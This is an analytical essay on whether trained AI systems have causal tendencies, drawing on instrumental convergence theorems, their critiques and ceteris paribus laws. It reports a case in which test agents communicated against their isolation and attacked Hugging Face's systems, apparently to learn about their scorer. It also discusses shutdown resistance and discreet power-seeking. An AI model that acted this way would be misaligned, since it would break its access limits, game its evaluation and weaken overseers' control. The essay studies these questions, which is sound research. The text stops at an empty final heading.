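# Do trained AI systems have tendencies that cause their behaviour, or only behaviour that can be described as a tendency?

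## What it means to say that an AI system has a tendency

Trained AI systems behave in patterns. A chatbot may agree with its users more often than the facts warrant. A model may readily take up some tasks and decline others, and a program working through a long job may gather passwords and computing time that nobody asked it to. Researchers describe such patterns with words from psychology and economics, such as "preferences", "propensities", "drives" and "motives". "Tendency" is more neutral. It means a pattern in what a system does across situations, without implying any particular cause.

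Suppose a researcher offers a model 200 choices between a larger and a smaller amount of computing credit, and it takes the larger amount 180 times. She then says, "This model prefers more computing credits to fewer." She may mean only that it took the larger amount in 180 of the 200 choices. She may be predicting that it will probably take the larger amount the next time someone offers it. Or she may mean that something inside the model responds to the amount on offer and moves the choice towards the larger one.

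The count can be right even if the forecast is wrong, for instance because the developer replaced the model overnight. The forecast can also come true for reasons unrelated to amounts. Because the same English sentence can express all of these claims, people can easily collect evidence for the count and then argue as if they had found the cause.

### How a language model comes to choose

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The text that a user or developer supplies is called the prompt. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts and that ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. In doing so, it calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations, anew for each text. Other software then samples a token, meaning it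 picks one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it further on example answers and graded attempts. This stage, called post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. An agent here is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output can execute commands or send messages.

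A model's "choice" between two amounts of credit is therefore usually a random draw. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer naming the larger amount, it will take the larger amount in about nine runs out of ten, and the exceptions need no special explanation. Developers can also set the software to take the most probable token every time. A model at 0.9 and a model at 0.51 would then both take the larger amount in every run, so counting their choices would not show how strong each model's leaning is.

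The cause of a model's behaviour may lie in its weights, its activations or its prompt. Anything stored in the weights carries over from one conversation to the next, while activations last only for the run. The prompt comes from outside the model. If it contains the line "you want as many credits as possible", a model that takes the larger amount may just be following instructions.

The strength of an influence on a choice is easier to measure in log-odds than in percentages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0; a probability of 90% means odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.2. The difference between the scales matters most near 0% and 100%. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the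 UK government's AI Security Institute of what makes models act against their users' intentions, compares a rise from 1% to 5% with a rise from 50% to 54%. Both are four percentage points, but the first increases the odds roughly fivefold and the second by about a sixth. Going from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds in each case, which adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. In a statistical model of the kind used in the study, influences on a choice can then be added together, so the log-odds are a baseline plus one term for each feature of the situation.

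### Omohundro's drives

The idea that AI systems have tendencies with exceptions is older than today's language models. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These included drives to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

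His standard illustration is a chess robot whose utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is) rewards only winning games. An unplugged robot cannot win games, so any plan that keeps it running scores higher than one that does not. More computing power also helps it win, as does money for chess books and tutors. The goals of surviving and getting rich therefore follow from the chess goal, without anyone building them in, if the robot is capable enough to work out what helps it win.

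Under that definition, we should expect a system to have the drive unless we have special information about it, but exceptions are possible. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) listed odd cases in which a system would fail to protect its own utility function. One is a system whose utility depends on the contents of its own stored utility function. Another is a system whose utility function would take too many resources to store in full. A third is a system that gains in a conflict by visibly committing itself to retaliate, even at a loss.

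The definition also suggests that something persists when the drive does not show, though this depends on the wording. Read strictly, the 2008 phrase makes the drive absent once something counteracts it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, wrote instead of tendencies that "will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them", which lets a drive exist without appearing in behaviour. The talk fits this later wording better. In it, he imagined designers blocking a system's access to its own code, or giving it a kind of revulsion against changing itself. The system would treat the obstacle as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do the forbidden computation. The goal survives the block, along with the planning that made self-improvement useful. His remedy is to counteract the drive by adding terms to the utility function that give weight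 to other people's interests.

So Omohundro was making a causal claim, at least about a machine that works out which action best serves its goal. Whether that claim also holds for trained systems depends in part on instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few intermediate aims.

### Stable, defeasible, causal

A pattern reported as a tendency in a trained model may be stable, defeasible or causal, and it may have some of these properties without the others. It is stable if it comes back when someone repeats the test, rewords the prompt or changes the setting. It is defeasible if it holds unless something interferes, so that an exception does not by itself refute it. It is causal if some feature of the system helps to produce the behaviour.

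Suppose the researcher with the 200 choices always printed the larger amount first, and the model tends to choose whatever comes first. She will get 90% again whenever she repeats the test, even though the size of the amount plays no role in the result. Swapping the order would reveal this.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the larger amount under every prompt that anyone tries. The 30% of runs that go the other way result from random sampling, not from anything interfering. These exceptions don't make the pattern a defeasible tendency, because that also requires defeaters, which are factors that stop the tendency from showing in behaviour.

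A tendency can also influence a model's choices even when the model usually chooses the other way. Suppose the model starts at even odds, the larger amount adds 2.2 to the log-odds of taking it, and a warning in the prompt that the credits belong to someone else subtracts 3. The total is −0.8, a probability of about 31%. An observer who saw only these trials would conclude that the model avoids larger amounts. But the larger amount still adds 2.2 to the log-odds, and without that addition the probability would be about 5%. In this example the warning outweighs the tendency, but a warning could instead switch the tendency off, so that the size of the amount no longer affected the choice. The overall rate in one condition is not enough to tell which of these happened.

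Most of the dispute is over whether tendencies cause behaviour. On the causal view, a tendency is, or rests on, a feature of the system that helps to produce its behaviour, presumably something in the weights that is reflected in the activations. Changing that feature alone should then change what the system does.

On the descriptive view, naming a tendency or a preference only summarises behaviour. Someone who holds this view can accept that the weights and the prompt cause every output, but denies that "prefers more credits" refers to one of those causes.

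It is easy to slide from describing a pattern in behaviour to claiming an internal cause. In his talk, Omohundro appealed to a theorem from economics, according to which an agent must behave *as if* it maximised expected utility or else leave itself open to exploitation. The theorem describes only the pattern of an agent's choices. A little later, he treated the utility function as an object stored inside the machine, which the machine guards against tampering. The theorem alone does not support that step, but he argued separately that a system that rewrites itself needs a clear record of its present goals, so that later versions will serve them.

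### Why the difference matters for prediction

A summary of a model's past choices covers cases like the ones observed. Two hundred choices between small amounts of credit, in a test with nothing at stake, are weak evidence of how the model would choose between large amounts, or whether it would deceive someone to get credits. One can extend the summary to a new case by assuming that it resembles the old ones in the respects that matter, but which respects matter depends on what produced the choices.

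Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that interferes with attempts to shut it down much less often than other models do. It may have less of a propensity for self-preservation, or less of a propensity to interfere with any process that people have set up, including shutdown. Both explanations may fit the observed rates equally well. They lead to different predictions when a threat to the model's existence does not look like a shutdown procedure, since only a model with less of a propensity for self-preservation should be unusually passive there. The researchers advise varying the situation, for instance by comparing cases where the model can affect the outcome with cases where it cannot, and inferring the underlying properties from how the behaviour changes.

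The chess robot raises a version of the same problem. One robot could have the goal of winning games, and another the goal of raising the number in an internal register that counts its wins. As long as winning is the only way to raise the number, nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play. If both could write to the register directly, the second could achieve its goal without playing chess.

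A causal claim about a system's behaviour implies more than a summary of that behaviour, but it is also easier to get wrong, because it can fit every observation so far and still be mistaken about the cause. This is a reason to test causal claims by changing the system or its circumstances, and some reason to doubt claims about motive that rest on observation alone.

### A claim about what moved a group of agents

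A current claim of this kind comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

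Besides those counts, METR made a claim about the cause of the attack, which it said "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than by a wish to steal the answers.

Part of the support comes from the agents' circumstances. Each agent had to extract a secret string from a target program by one prescribed method, which was impossible for many of them. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to reconstruct the strings by other means. According to their written reasoning, they held back because they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. An agent that expected this would have had little use for stolen answers, but details of the scorer might have been very useful. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. If so, the agents'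 behaviour was based on an expectation they had formed from a published paper about the test, not on an actual feature of the scoring.

The rest of the evidence comes from the reasoning text that the agents produced before acting. METR had AI systems label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several labels allowed per agent. The labels included access to the scorer or information about it for 97 agents, solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89, shared infrastructure or credentials for 66, and helping other agents for 21. When asked for one primary motive per agent, the labelling systems chose the scorer for around 60% of the agents and solutions or earlier records for roughly 30%.

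One agent, which had been coordinating much of the group's work, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs. When the agents it had assigned to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. If a motive was causing the agent's effort, we would expect that effort to drop once it no longer served the motive. But the agent's record ends shortly afterwards, and METR notes that the agent may just have run out of budget.

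The labels should be treated with some caution. The investigators did not have time to check them in detail, and they found that the labelling model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading. They also thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want earlier records in order to learn about the scorer. And a label describes what an agent wrote, which does not by itself show that the written reasoning produced the action. I put more weight on the argument from circumstances, which does not depend on the labels, though it also draws on the agents' written reasoning.

 

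The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things under other conditions, or how training had produced the behaviour. In principle, an experiment could distinguish between the two leading motives by giving some agents a full description of the scorer in advance, changing nothing else, and checking whether they still join the attack. The description should remove most of the reason to attack if the agents wanted to understand the scorer, but not if they wanted solutions. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

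## Tendencies of most possible agents and of one trained system

A robot built to prove theorems or sell shoes would have a use for money and computing power, just as Omohundro's chess robot would. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the same is true of agents with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which calls an intermediate aim convergent if reaching it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and if this holds "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such aims. Later writers grouped most of his examples, such as survival and resources, under power. In Joseph Carlsmith's version, quoted in Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue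 power by default?* (2025), agents that misbehave in pursuit of a problematic objective "will generally have incentives, other things equal, to gain and maintain forms of power".

"Other things equal" allows for exceptions, since an agent can have an incentive to gain power and still decline because the drawbacks are too great. Bostrom also objected to Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that has to be resisted with willpower. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but they have no drive to file them and would feel no urge to do so if the government abolished the requirement. On this reading, a convergent tendency comes from the system's final goal and planning, with no separate cause inside the system, and it ends when the resource stops being useful.

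### Tarsney's model

Tarsney states the thesis precisely enough to prove parts of it. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of branching paths that each end in an outcome. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. Any complete plan for the tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a larger range of lotteries from the first. The agent always picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

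Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's final goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function. It must also give every region of possible utility functions some chance, and give no chance to agents that value all outcomes equally. More power is convergent in his "strict" sense if the agent is more likely than not to choose it under every draw that meets these conditions.

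A small example shows how this works. Take three outcomes, A, B and C, and give them the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders and so six possible agents, which symmetry makes equally likely. (Tarsney's own set of agents is infinite, but six are enough to show the pattern.)

Each agent can either choose freely among A, B and C or enter a lottery that gives each a one-third chance. All six take the free choice, which is worth 1 to them, over the lottery, which is worth about 0.53. If the alternative is B for certain instead of the lottery, the four agents that like A or C best still take the free choice. The two that like B best can get it either way, so they pick at random, and the overall chance of taking the free choice is 5/6. If the choice is then limited to A and C, only those four agents take it, a chance of 2/3.

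Tarsney proves general versions of the first two results. If one position extends another's range of lotteries in every direction, a random agent chooses it with probability 1. If it only adds some lotteries, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. When the larger range does not contain the smaller one, as in the choice between A and C, the result may guarantee only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the larger range as the other. Tarsney gives a case in which exactly half of the agents choose a position with two lotteries, because every agent that would use the extra lottery would have chosen that position without it.

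### Options that power does not rank

Many pairs of options differ in the kind of power they give. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. Another position lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If the best outcome has utility 1, the middle one m and the worst 0, the first position is worth (1 + m)/2 and the second is worth (3 + m)/5, so the first is better exactly when m is above 1/3.

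With m at 0.6, as before, all six agents take the veto, which is worth 0.8 against 0.72 for the boost. They are happy with most outcomes, so they gain more from protection against the worst. With m at 0.2, the agents are harder to please and gain more from a better chance of the best outcome, so all six take the boost, which is worth 0.64 against 0.6 for the veto. Both sets of agents are perfectly symmetric, yet they make opposite choices. Tarsney uses the extreme versions, with m at 1 and at 0, to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

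An agent's choices are easier to predict when it can get close to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the example, absolute power is worth 1 to every agent, and no other position can be worth more. If an agent can get its chosen outcome with a probability of 90%, and the other two have 5% each, its position is worth 0.9 + 0.05m. That beats the boost for every value of m, and it beats the veto unless m is above about 0.89. So the closer a position is to absolute power, the less we need to know about an agent's goals to predict that it will take that position. Tarsney adds that the thesis may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world of many rivals, where nobody can get close to absolute power and seeking more power has serious drawbacks.

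### From a set of agents to one system

Four of the six agents choose between A and C rather than take B, which is a fact about the set as a whole. An agent whose favourite is B takes B every time and has no internal tendency towards the larger range of options. Similarly, most utility functions could favour acquiring resources while a particular model has no tendency to acquire them. The claim that a particular model tends to acquire resources is about that one system, and it could be true of a model that picked up the habit in training and has no final goal that the resources would serve.

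To get from the claim about most utility functions to an expectation about one model, we need several further premises:

- The model pursues goals, in the sense that it ranks outcomes and selects actions for their expected effect on them.
- Training produces goals roughly as a symmetric random draw would, at least for the outcomes at stake.
- The model faces options that power does rank, and it can tell which gives it more.
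- The gain in power is worth its cost to the model, including any aversion the model has to the means.

Even with all of these premises, we can conclude only that the model will probably choose power. Its final goal and its planning would cause that choice, without any separate attraction to resources. Tarsney says explicitly that he has not argued for anything like the premise about training.

The best-known theorems in this area are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Turner has since argued against treating convergence as a fact about the world that holds whatever an AI system's "psychology" is like, meaning anything that affects how the system computes its next action. The world determines which plans are possible and how much less successful a safe plan would be, but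 which plan the system picks also depends on the system itself.

Turner thinks people often confuse the claim that most goals favour similar actions with the claim that most plans for achieving some very hard goal are dangerous. The first depends on an assumption about how a system turns a goal into a plan, and the second on an assumption about which successful plans the system would find and accept. A system averse to lying, for example, would settle on a different plan from one without that aversion. Turner acknowledges that training hard for success might by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, because so many successful plans are dangerous. This may be right, but it is a prediction about how training affects the way a system chooses plans, so it still depends on the kind of assumption Turner says is needed.

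### Extending the theorems to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the mathematics. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which they model as a reward for each state of its environment, and they consider every goal that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

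The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the agent reaches a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a state that it visits once. Carrying on leads to states that it can revisit indefinitely, collecting the reward each time. If the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, a goal can favour shutting down only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than every repeatable state. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any repeatable state therefore produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the agent visited neither state in training. With n repeatable states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour carrying on, which is at least 90% when there are nine repeatable states.

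The result shows that good behaviour in training does not by itself rule out avoiding shutdown later. The 90% figure is much less secure, because it depends on the agent's goal being drawn uniformly at random from all the goals that fit its training, and on the new situation never leading back to a state from training. Together these assumptions mean that training has no influence on how the agent values the states that matter for the choice. Training on a wide range of text and tasks presumably does influence how a model treats situations it has not met, for better or worse. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold.

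### The doubts of Gallow and Thorstad

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference that agents will pursue power because it would be useful to them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He has many uses for the money he could get by robbing a bank, but he would not rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

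Tarsney's model partly meets this objection, because it is about what agents choose. If an agent cares about the harm a robbery does, the utility it assigns to the outcome already reflects that harm. The model does leave out an aversion to the act itself. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the overall bias may remain. But we do know something about trained models, whose developers try to give them such aversions.

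Gallow also runs his own test with randomly drawn desires. He allows the agent to care about which act it performed, so two acts never lead to exactly the same outcome. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one brings resources. With more acts to choose from, he finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a risky act averages over several outcomes, which pulls it towards the middle, so an act with one certain outcome is more often the best (and more often the worst). He also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later, but none towards survival or resources as such. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping desires.

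Tarsney's best reply is that survival and resources usually allow more choices later. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Gallow could answer that being destroyed and sitting idle are different outcomes, and that an agent may care which one it gets. This distinction weakens the bias without removing it. If the three-outcome example counts reaching B directly and reaching it through the free choice as different outcomes, there are four outcomes, three of them available through the free choice. With no ties, the free choice then contains the agent's favourite in 3/4 of cases, down from 5/6. Gallow's conclusion still has force, because gaining power in the ordinary sense can reduce an agent's options. In an example of Gallow's that Thorstad reports, an agent that disempowered humanity would have fewer others to interact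 with.

Thorstad mainly objects to counting utility functions. In Turner's model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so relatively few reward functions make it the best choice. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The objection that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same would also undermine the original argument about shutdown, because it implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

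Thorstad also calls facts about rearranged values "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown above all else will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would have made it resist. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. It is easy to describe a version of him with those two values swapped, but he could not easily have grown up that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

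This seems to me a decisive objection to reading the theorems as forecasts about a particular model, but it does not show that trained models lack a tendency to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a better argument for expecting that tendency, which does not rely on a random draw. Seeking power often leads to useful results that training rewards. If developers penalise the power-seeking they can see, they may reward discreet forms of it.

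Thorstad is more optimistic about training, partly because language models understand moral reasons well. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it replied that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with tools, and the attack on Hugging Face is a reason for caution.

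### Imposed ends and accidents

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains such tendencies without counting possible agents. He treats an AI system as an artefact whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment. Aristotle's "hypothetical necessity" is what a given end requires, as a house requires bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. Similarly, if training rewards long-term planning and the system then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary for success, even though nobody specified it as a goal.

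Other tendencies arise by accident, when unrelated causes happen to coincide. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market for vegetables and runs into someone who repays him a debt. For an AI system, the causes might be a quirk of the training data, a user's request and a feature of the network it runs on. The system could then appear to pursue an instrumental goal, even though its behaviour doesn't follow from any end that people imposed.

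Unlike the theorems, Fourie's account applies to one system at a time. But "necessary" is often too strong, since resources may help with a task that the system could finish without them. The end that developers impose may also differ from what training built into the system, as it did in CoinRun. Fourie treats talk of a system "pursuing" objectives as a description of how it functions, so his account does not establish that the system has an inner goal.

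Fourie proposes shortening a system's planning horizon to make acquiring resources less necessary. This suggests a way to test whether a model gathers passwords because a long task requires them or because of an accident of training. If the task is the cause, the model should gather fewer when the task is short and needs none. Otherwise, shortening the task may make little difference.

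## Regularities that have exceptions

Omohundro says his drives are present "unless explicitly counteracted", and Carlsmith says misbehaving agents have incentives to gain power "other things equal". Economists routinely use hedges like these, often in the Latin form *ceteris paribus*. A hedged claim can be true despite exceptions, but philosophers of science have long argued about whether a claim compatible with any exception is informative.

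The standard example in economics is that people prefer more of a good to less. Exceptions include someone who has just eaten turning down a second free dinner and an honest official turning down a bribe.

Suppose an AI agent that does paid jobs chooses between two offers 300 times. In 200 of the choices, neither job would harm anyone, and the agent takes the better-paid job 190 times. In the other 100, the better-paid job would harm a user, for instance by revealing the user's address, and the agent takes it 5 times. A researcher concludes that, other things equal, the agent takes the better-paid job. Whether the harmful offers are counterexamples to her conclusion depends on what she means by "other things equal".

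### The dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) presents the problem as a dilemma, which the philosopher Marc Lange stated in 1993. For the economists' example, it goes like this:

1. If the claim is that people always prefer more of a good to less, a single exception makes it false, and there are many exceptions.
2. Adding the exceptions one at a time ("unless they are full", "unless it is a bribe") does not help, because any list leaves some out.
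3. Adding "unless something interferes" covers every exception at once. But if the only sign of interference is that someone did not prefer more, the claim amounts to "people prefer more, except when they don't".
4. No observation could conflict with that, so it tells us nothing about people.

The claim is therefore either false or empty. Strevens (2012) notes in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* that some writers think a complete list of exceptions would have to be infinitely long.

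Programmers face the same problem when they want software to reason with rules such as "carnivores eat meat", since the panda is a carnivore that mostly eats plants. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024), in *Know your exceptions*, distinguish three ways a case can clash with a rule. In a counterexample the rule is wrong, in an error the case is faulty, and in an exception both are correct. If the model turns down a larger payment, the researcher's claim may be wrong, her script may have misread the answer, or the refusal may be an exception. To answer the dilemma, she has to say what entitles her to call the refusal an exception rather than a counterexample.

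A seemingly endless list of exceptions can sometimes be described briefly. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) discuss the rule that a heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature. The rule fails if, for example, someone hammers on the end of the bar or encases it in something rigid. A physicist can exclude all such cases with the condition that no external stresses act on the bar. Similarly, in the model's case, "harm to a user" covers leaked addresses, deleted files and dangerous medical advice, but not the ten harmless offers that the model turned down.

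### Mill and Hausman on economics

John Stuart Mill argued that a properly stated law has no exceptions. A rising balloon seems to be an exception to the law that heavy bodies fall. In an 1836 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that the real law is that all heavy bodies *tend* to fall. The resistance of the air follows another law, and both laws operate on the balloon. An apparent exception to a law is, in Mill's words, "some other and distinct principle cutting into the former".

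Mill thought of economics in the same way. Economists treat people as if they did nothing but acquire and consume wealth, though he added that no economist was ever so absurd as to believe this. When several causes produce an effect together, he wanted to study each one separately and then combine the results. On this view, "people prefer more of a good to less" describes one cause of what people do. A full stomach and an honest character are disturbing causes, which also affect what people do and have their own laws.

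The philosopher Daniel Hausman's account of inexact laws stays closer to observable regularities. As Earman and Roberts (1999) report it in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, the phrase "other things being equal" always has the same meaning, but the context determines which things have to be equal. "Other things being equal, every F is a G" is true if the context picks out some condition C such that everything that is both F and C is G. It expresses a law if "everything that is both F and C is G" is a law without exceptions. When an economist claims that demand for a good rises as its price falls, C is roughly that people's tastes and the prices of other goods stay the same.

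Earman and Roberts doubt that the context can supply so much. Many physical events could stop people from buying, and economists are unlikely to be able to rule them all out in the vocabulary of economics. The condition might also hold too rarely for the law to be of much use. They see more merit in Hausman's discussion of when it is reasonable to accept an inexact generalisation as a law, and they name one factor, reliability.

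For the model, C might be that the job harms nobody. The ten refusals of harmless offers refute the claim that the model always takes the larger payment when C holds. But a language model samples its answers at random, so it makes more sense to claim a rate, such as that it takes the larger payment in at least 90% of harmless offers. It did so in 190 out of 200, which fits that claim, and a rate of 70% in a large new sample would refute it.

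### Held constant, undisturbed, or usual

"Other things equal" can mean that other factors stay the same. A driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to have an accident than the same driver with less, in the same car and on the same road. Other factors may also affect the outcome, as long as they do not differ between the two situations. The claim about the model would be that raising the payment for a job, and changing nothing else, makes it more likely to take the job.

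The researcher can test this by choosing at random which offers get a higher payment. Randomising makes the two groups of offers alike in every other respect, apart from chance differences, so she doesn't need to know which other factors matter. If the model takes the higher-paid jobs no more often than the rest, the claim is false. She does have to watch for side effects. For example, the model might turn down a job because a very high payment makes it look like a scam.

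"Other things being equal" can also mean that nothing interferes. The law that planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, requires other forces to be absent, not just constant. Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal*, points out that no planet actually moves in an ellipse, because other planets pull on it. Many hedged laws seem to have no true instances for this reason. A claim about what the model does when nothing interferes might never apply either, since every prompt contains something besides the payment. The claim becomes testable if the researcher specifies what counts as interference. If she lists only harm to a user, frequent refusals of harmless offers would refute it.

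Finally, people sometimes say "other things equal" when they mean "usually". The model took the larger payment in 195 of the 300 choices, or 65%, but that figure depends on the mix of offers. With 100 harmless offers and 200 harmful ones, and the same rates for each kind, it would have taken the larger payment 105 times, or 35%. The claim that it usually takes the larger payment would then be false, even though the model would be the same. Refuting such a claim requires a sample, drawn from the population the claim is about, in which the model takes the larger payment less than half the time. Even if the claim is true, the size of the payment may have no effect on the model's choices.

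### Independent evidence of interference

In 1995, the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried to specify when a hedged law has content. They compared the hedge to a cheque because anyone who asserts the law promises that something other than the law can explain each exception. If an exception has no such explanation, the hedge is worthless.

Roughly, they set three conditions. First, the law must be about properties that are fit to appear in laws. Second, for each exception, some factor must explain both the exception and something else that neither follows logically from the exception nor depends causally on it. Third, the law must either help to explain at least one case or have at least one exception that is explained in this way.

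Harm to a user seems to pass this test. It explains why the model turned down the better-paid job, and it would also explain why the model refuses similar requests when nobody offers money. On this reading, the claim is false if the model refuses a larger payment and no independent factor explains the refusal. In practice, it is hard to show that no such factor exists, because failing to find one does not rule it out.

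A more serious problem is that Pietroski and Rey's conditions are too easy to meet. Earman and Roberts give the example of a "law" that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains how it responds to heat. The same is true of every other sphere that does not conduct, so this absurd law meets the conditions. It can do so because the conditions don't require any connection between being spherical and conducting electricity.

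Language models make the problem worse. The software that samples their answers usually computes its random numbers from a starting value. That value and the model's probabilities together explain any surprising choice. They also explain the wording of earlier sentences, which does not depend on the choice. Every exception therefore has an independent explanation, whatever the claim is, so "Other things equal, this model takes the smaller payment" would pass as well.

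Evidence that the payment matters is still missing. Earman and Roberts do not see how to define this sort of relevance without already relying on the idea of a law. But we can define it using the idea of an intervention, a change made to one factor alone. Woodward (2000) argues that a generalisation can be "invariant" even if it has exceptions. In his later work with Christopher Hitchcock, invariance requires at least that the stated relation between two quantities holds for two different values of the first when an intervention sets the value. If raising the payment makes the model more likely to take a job, the payment is relevant, but this result counts against the claim that the model favours smaller payments.

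### Normal conditions

Another problem with reading "other things being equal" as "nothing interferes" is that it allows laws about things that hardly ever happen. "Other things being equal, there are no clouds in the sky" could count as true, because whatever explains the clouds could count as interference. Some philosophers therefore take "other things being equal" to mean "under normal conditions".

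Gerhard Schurz, a contributor to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, interprets "birds can fly" as "birds normally can fly", which implies that most of them can. He expects this to stay true because natural selection has shaped living things to keep themselves in working order, and a kind of bird that usually failed to do so would have died out. Wolfgang Spohn defines normal conditions as those that mostly hold in our small region of space and time. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, provided that it is well made and not overstretched.

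The researcher could define normal conditions as the mix of offers users sent to the model last month. The claim is then false if the model often turns down the larger payment in a random sample of those offers. If a criminal group floods the marketplace with harmful jobs this month, she must keep the old definition or state a new claim. She cannot decide what is normal by looking at which offers the model accepted.

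Schurz's reason for trusting the claim about birds does not carry over easily to the model. Training may have shaped its behaviour, but developers can deploy it in situations quite unlike its training. And a claim about normal conditions cannot be used to predict behaviour in abnormal ones, which are often what safety researchers most want to know about.

### A tendency that acts without showing

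Mill's account does apply to abnormal conditions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright developed a similar view, on which laws describe capacities that things keep from one situation to another. For example, a magnet still pulls on a paper clip that someone is holding down. This view would explain why scientists use results from well-shielded experiments to understand the messier world outside.

Earman and Roberts object that a tendency can be present without being the dominant influence, so citing it does not explain what happened. Defenders of tendencies reply that we often know how several influences combine. Forces, for example, add up by a known rule, so the magnet's pull helps explain how hard one has to press on the clip.

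One possible rule for the model is that influences add up in log-odds, as in the example of the computing credits. Suppose that doubling the larger payment adds 1 to the log-odds of taking it. With harmless offers, this would raise the rate at which the model takes it from 95% to about 98%. If harm outweighs the attraction of money without removing it, the same doubling should raise the rate for harmful offers from 5% to about 12.5%.

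If the rate for harmful offers stays at 5% in a large sample, this version of the claim is false. Someone defending the claim could reply that the influences combine in some other way, but they would have to say how and test the new rule on new choices. They could also reply that the model still has the tendency but harm switches it off, much as something can stop a fragile glass from breaking when struck. That may be true, but the tendency would then not help explain what the model does with harmful offers.

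### Whether anyone can test a hedged claim

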